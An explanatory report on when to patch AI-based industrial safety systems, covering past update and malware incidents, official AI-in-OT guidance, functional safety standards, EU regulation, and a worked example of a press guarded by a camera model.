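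Many customers thought they had already delayed Falcon's updates by setting it to stay one or two versions behind the newest release, but that setting covered only the program, not its detection rules. A plant that pins the version of its inference server could make the same mistake if the server still downloads a model, chat template or settings file automatically.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many that already had it crashed each time they started and couldn't download the correction. Staff had to start them in recovery mode, often one by one, and delete the file by hand. A factory's rollback plan therefore has to work on computers that no longer start, for example by keeping the previous version on a second disk.

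This outage mostly affected office computers and servers, so it is only indirect evidence about factories. It was also the kind of fault that a staged rollout catches easily, because the computers crashed within minutes. If an update makes a camera model miss one more hand in a thousand, the first stage could run for weeks without anybody noticing the change.

### Industrial incidents on both sides

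In March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia installed an update on a computer in the plant's business network. The computer collected chemical data from a control system and kept the two sets of data synchronised. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing values as a drop in the cooling water and shut down the reactor, which stayed off for about 48 hours. The safety systems worked as designed and nobody was hurt, but the engineer hadn't known that restarting the business computer would affect the reactor.

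WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted files and demanded payment, is the best-known example of harm from a missing update. It began to spread on 12 May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier. Renault halted production at several factories, and in June Honda stopped a car plant near Tokyo for a day after finding the program on its network. In August 2018, almost 17 months after the fix, a variant got into the chipmaker TSMC through a newly installed tool and spread to production machines. TSMC at first expected the disruption to reduce that quarter's revenue by about 3%.

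These cases don't establish which danger is greater. Public records probably understate the harm from updates, because a worm that stops factories in many countries makes the news, while a plant has little reason to disclose a failed update. All of the losses were in production and money, but the Saudi attack came closer to physical harm because it targeted controllers that exist to prevent accidents.

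### Attacks that use AI agents

Attackers may be increasingly likely to reach unpatched machines. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), CISA said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on critical infrastructure organisations.

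The technical details in the FBI's warning are mostly about searching for login pages, guessing passwords and testing web services, and don't include attacks on industrial controllers. The warning is therefore good evidence of faster attacks on the office networks around a plant, but weaker evidence of a direct threat to the machines. The route from the office networks to the machines matters most, because these agents quickly combine several minor weaknesses to gain control.

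The FBI recommends first fixing vulnerabilities on a path to critical systems, whatever their severity scores. It also recommends that containment start automatically, for instance by disconnecting an affected computer, and that people review the action afterwards. In a factory, someone has to decide beforehand which connection the system will cut. Cutting the link between the office and the production line is usually harmless for a while, but cutting the one between a safety camera and its machine would at best stop the machine and at worst leave it running unprotected.

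### Official guidance on AI in industrial systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) is voluntary advice that nine security agencies from seven countries published jointly in December 2025. It places typical uses of AI on a scale from field devices such as sensors (level 0) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). Predictive models usually work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

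For updates, the most useful advice concerns testing and fallback:

- Operators should test an AI system on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then on the live process.
- If the AI fails or its results fall below a set threshold, the process should return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Suppliers should provide an SBOM, explain where their models come from and tell customers if they learn that the AI can give improper advice.
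- Data should flow out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way in.

The third item covers a gap in ordinary vulnerability databases. If a supplier finds that its model misses hands in dark gloves, it probably has no CVE record to publish, but under such a contract it would still have to warn its customers.

CISA and its partners also recommend continuously refining models with new data from the plant. This can keep a model accurate as equipment ages, but it conflicts with how engineers certify safety functions, because each refinement produces new weights, which count as a software change in a safety function. CISA and its partners recommend validating models in a simulated environment before each deployment, and acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that industry requires.

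### What functional safety standards require after a change

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as by stopping a machine when a guard opens. The basic international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function in frequent use, level 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours of operation.

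No realistic test can demonstrate such a rate, because it would have to run for about 30 million hours, or some 3,400 years, without a failure. This figure comes from the same reasoning that gave about 3,000 cases for a failure rate of one in a thousand. Engineers therefore rely on evidence about how they designed and checked the system, as well as on tests of the finished system. A change to the software can invalidate that evidence even if the new version works perfectly.

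Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a software change starts with a documented request and an analysis of which safety functions the change could affect. Engineers then repeat development from the earliest affected stage. They must recheck the changed module and usually the modules that depend on it. At safety integrity levels 3 and 4, the standard highly recommends revalidating the complete system.

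The amount of work a patch requires depends on the impact analysis. If the press controller and the web page that displays its statistics run on separate computers, an update to the web page may need little more than a note explaining why it can't affect the press. If both run on one inference server, the engineers have to consider every shared library and the GPU driver. Designers can make later security patches much easier by keeping network-facing parts separate from the safety function.

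IEC 61508 gives little guidance on the model itself. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against that at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known methods are sufficient. A neural network that interprets camera images would normally be in the second class at best. The report also describes how a simpler, conventional function can supervise the AI and take over if necessary. It contains guidance but no requirements; its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them.

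### European law on automatic updates

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products that contain software. Its annex, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires manufacturers to be able to fix flaws through security updates. "Where applicable", these updates must install automatically by default, with an easy way for users to opt out.

Recital 56, in the law's explanatory introduction, exempts two groups of products from this duty: those mainly intended as components of other products, and those for which users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates. The second group includes products used in industrial environments where an automatic update "could cause interference with operations". The manufacturer must still tell users about flaws and make security updates available without delay, but industrial customers can decide when to install them.

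The Act could also make patches easier to test. Under Recital 57, manufacturers should provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. A supplier that sold a product containing vLLM would have reason to backport a fix rather than pass on a release with several hundred other changes. Manufacturers must also draw up an SBOM, but the minimum quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) covers only top-level dependencies. An SBOM that met this minimum could omit libraries copied into Python packages.

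Manufacturers have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, and for longer if people can reasonably expect to use the product longer. The European Union gives industrial control systems as an example of such longer-lived products. The support period a manufacturer chooses may still be shorter than the 15 or more years that a machine may run.

The second law, the Machinery Regulation, requires a machine to record interventions in its safety software and to identify the software it needs to operate safely, under its section on protection against corruption. The section on control systems requires a log of safety software versions loaded after the sale, to be kept for five years after each upload. An update bot that replaced a library without logging the change could put the machine in breach of these rules.

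The Regulation can also turn a machine's owner into its legal manufacturer. According to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, this happens when someone makes a change that the original manufacturer didn't foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. That person must then carry out a full conformity assessment. The legal definition is somewhat narrower, because the change must also call for certain new protective measures. Many library updates would not meet that definition, but the owner needs an impact analysis to know. A plant that installs only versions supplied by the manufacturer runs much less risk of becoming the legal manufacturer.

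The rules for AI functions follow a separate timetable. A July 2026 law moved the AI Act's technical requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cites a vision system that detects humans as an example of the devices concerned. According to the UK government's analysis in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the stricter rules apply only if two conditions hold. The AI must perform a safety function or endanger people if it fails, and the machine must be on the Regulation's list of types subject to outside assessment. Manufacturers can assess some of the listed types themselves if they follow harmonised standards. The UK government expects few current machines to meet both conditions.

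| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting (Cyber Resilience Act) |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation must apply |

In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for the Regulation's cybersecurity parts to be delayed until December 2027, arguing that manufacturers would otherwise go through two rounds of compliance work. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, notes that the technical standard for protection against corruption was running late. In August, EUROGIP and the Department for the Economy still gave 20 January 2027 as the Regulation's start date and mentioned no exception.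 Machines placed on the market before that date can remain on sale under the old rules, according to a separate IBF Solutions article.

### The argument for faster patching

Delaying a patch until the yearly shutdown leaves a known flaw in place for months, and attackers can use AI to search for unpatched systems with little effort. Compensating controls make the delay safer, but they accumulate. After five years, a machine may depend on a dozen firewall rules that nobody fully understands, and one mistake in them can expose all its old flaws at once.

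Frequent updates can also be easier to test. If something goes wrong after a small update, there are few changes to examine. A plant that has gone three years without updates may have to replace the operating system, the GPU driver and the inference server together to fix an urgent flaw. Staff who install patches every month are also better at rolling them back than staff who last installed one two years ago.

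The IEC accepts that a plant may delay a patch if the cost of installing it outweighs the risk it removes, but does not excuse failing to evaluate that risk. A plant that delays patches when it has neither an inventory nor test equipment is neglecting the problem, because it has no means of weighing the risks of patching.

### The argument for holding back

Attackers exploit only a small percentage of recorded vulnerabilities, and on a production line they usually have to get through other defences first. An update, however, always changes the machine, and NIST warns that a patch can remove a vulnerability but introduce a greater risk to production or safety. If the vulnerability is in a feature that the plant has turned off, the patch may bring no benefit.

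Automatic updating also exposes the plant to malicious releases. Waiting before installing a release helps against these, but it does little to reveal a fault that appears only with this plant's lighting, gloves and machines.

The arguments for speed and for caution mostly concern different steps. Plants can automate the monitoring of advisories, the download and the first tests, and can book more maintenance windows. Caution is justified when installing the update on a machine that can injure someone. The difficult cases are urgent flaws in such machines.

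### A press with a safety camera

Suppose a worker feeds metal sheets into a press by hand. A camera watches the opening, and a model on a nearby inference server stops the press when a hand enters. The press runs only while it keeps receiving an "all clear" signal, so it also stops if the server crashes. The server has a port for uploading new models. A newly disclosed flaw lets anyone who can reach that port run code without logging in, and computers on the office network can reach it. A fixed version is available, but the next planned shutdown is ten weeks away.

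An attacker who controlled the server could send the "all clear" signal while a worker's hand was in the press, so the flaw endangers the worker as well as the company's data.

An untested update could cause the same injury without an attacker. The model might miss more hands, or it might still detect every hand but do so too late. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, assumes that at short range a hand moves at 2,000 millimetres per second. Leaving out the standard's other allowances, the camera has to detect the hand at least this far from the danger point:

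```text
distance = hand speed × (detection time + stopping time)

before the update:  2,000 × (0.080 + 0.120) = 400 mm
after the update:   2,000 × (0.110 + 0.120) = 460 mm
```

If the camera's zone begins 430 mm away, the old version is fast enough, but the new one, which is only 30 milliseconds slower, is not. Both versions would get the same score on an accuracy test that uses stored images. The calculation also has to use the slowest response, not the average, and a new server version might be slow only when it handles several cameras at once.

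The plant has three options:

| Option | Time with the port open | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate automatic update | Hours | Nobody has tested the safety function |
| Isolation, then a tested update after two weeks | Hours | An attack by a route that the isolation doesn't block |
| Waiting for the shutdown | Ten weeks | An attack through the known flaw |

To compare them with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of a successful attack is 0.1% a day while the port is open, and that isolation removes 95% of it. For simplicity, a successful attack and a dangerous fault in the update count as equally harmful.

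```text
waiting 70 days:            1 − 0.999^70        ≈ 6.8%
isolated for 14 days:       14 × 0.1% × 5%      = 0.07%
```

Waiting is the worst of the three options. Updating immediately is better than isolation only if fewer than about one update in 1,400 has a dangerous fault that the two weeks of testing would have caught. Nobody knows the rate for this server, but a new release of an inference server can change both its timing and its numerical results, so it would be unwise to assume a rate that low. If isolation removed only half the attacks, the threshold would rise to about one in 140, and the choice would be much closer.

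The plant should therefore isolate the server the same day. A firewall rule can block all its connections except those to the camera and the press controller, and someone should check from an office computer that the port is no longer reachable. They should also run the press through its stop test, in case the rule has blocked or delayed something the press needs.

Isolation doesn't remove an attacker who has got in. The team should compare the server's files with the supplier's hashes and check its logs. If the team can't rule out a break-in, the press has to stop until the server has been rebuilt or another approved guard protects the worker.

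The supplier then tests and approves the fixed version, preferably a backport with no other changes. The plant installs it on an identical computer away from the line and tests it with recorded images and a dummy hand, using the workers' real gloves and lighting. Staff count missed hands and measure the slowest response. They also stop the server to confirm that the missing "all clear" signal would still stop a press.

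If the tests succeed, the team can install the update during a short stop between shifts instead of waiting ten weeks, starting with one press if the plant has several. The team then repeats the dummy-hand test at the machine, records the new version, and keeps the old system on a second disk. A responsible engineer approves the restart. The firewall rule stays in place, partly because a rollback would bring back the flaw.

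If isolation would also cut off the camera, or if attackers are already using the flaw against the plant, the press in the example should instead stop at once and stay off until it has a tested update. If a separate light curtain protects the worker's hands and the camera only counts finished parts, the plant can let the server update itself overnight and roll back automatically if the counting fails.
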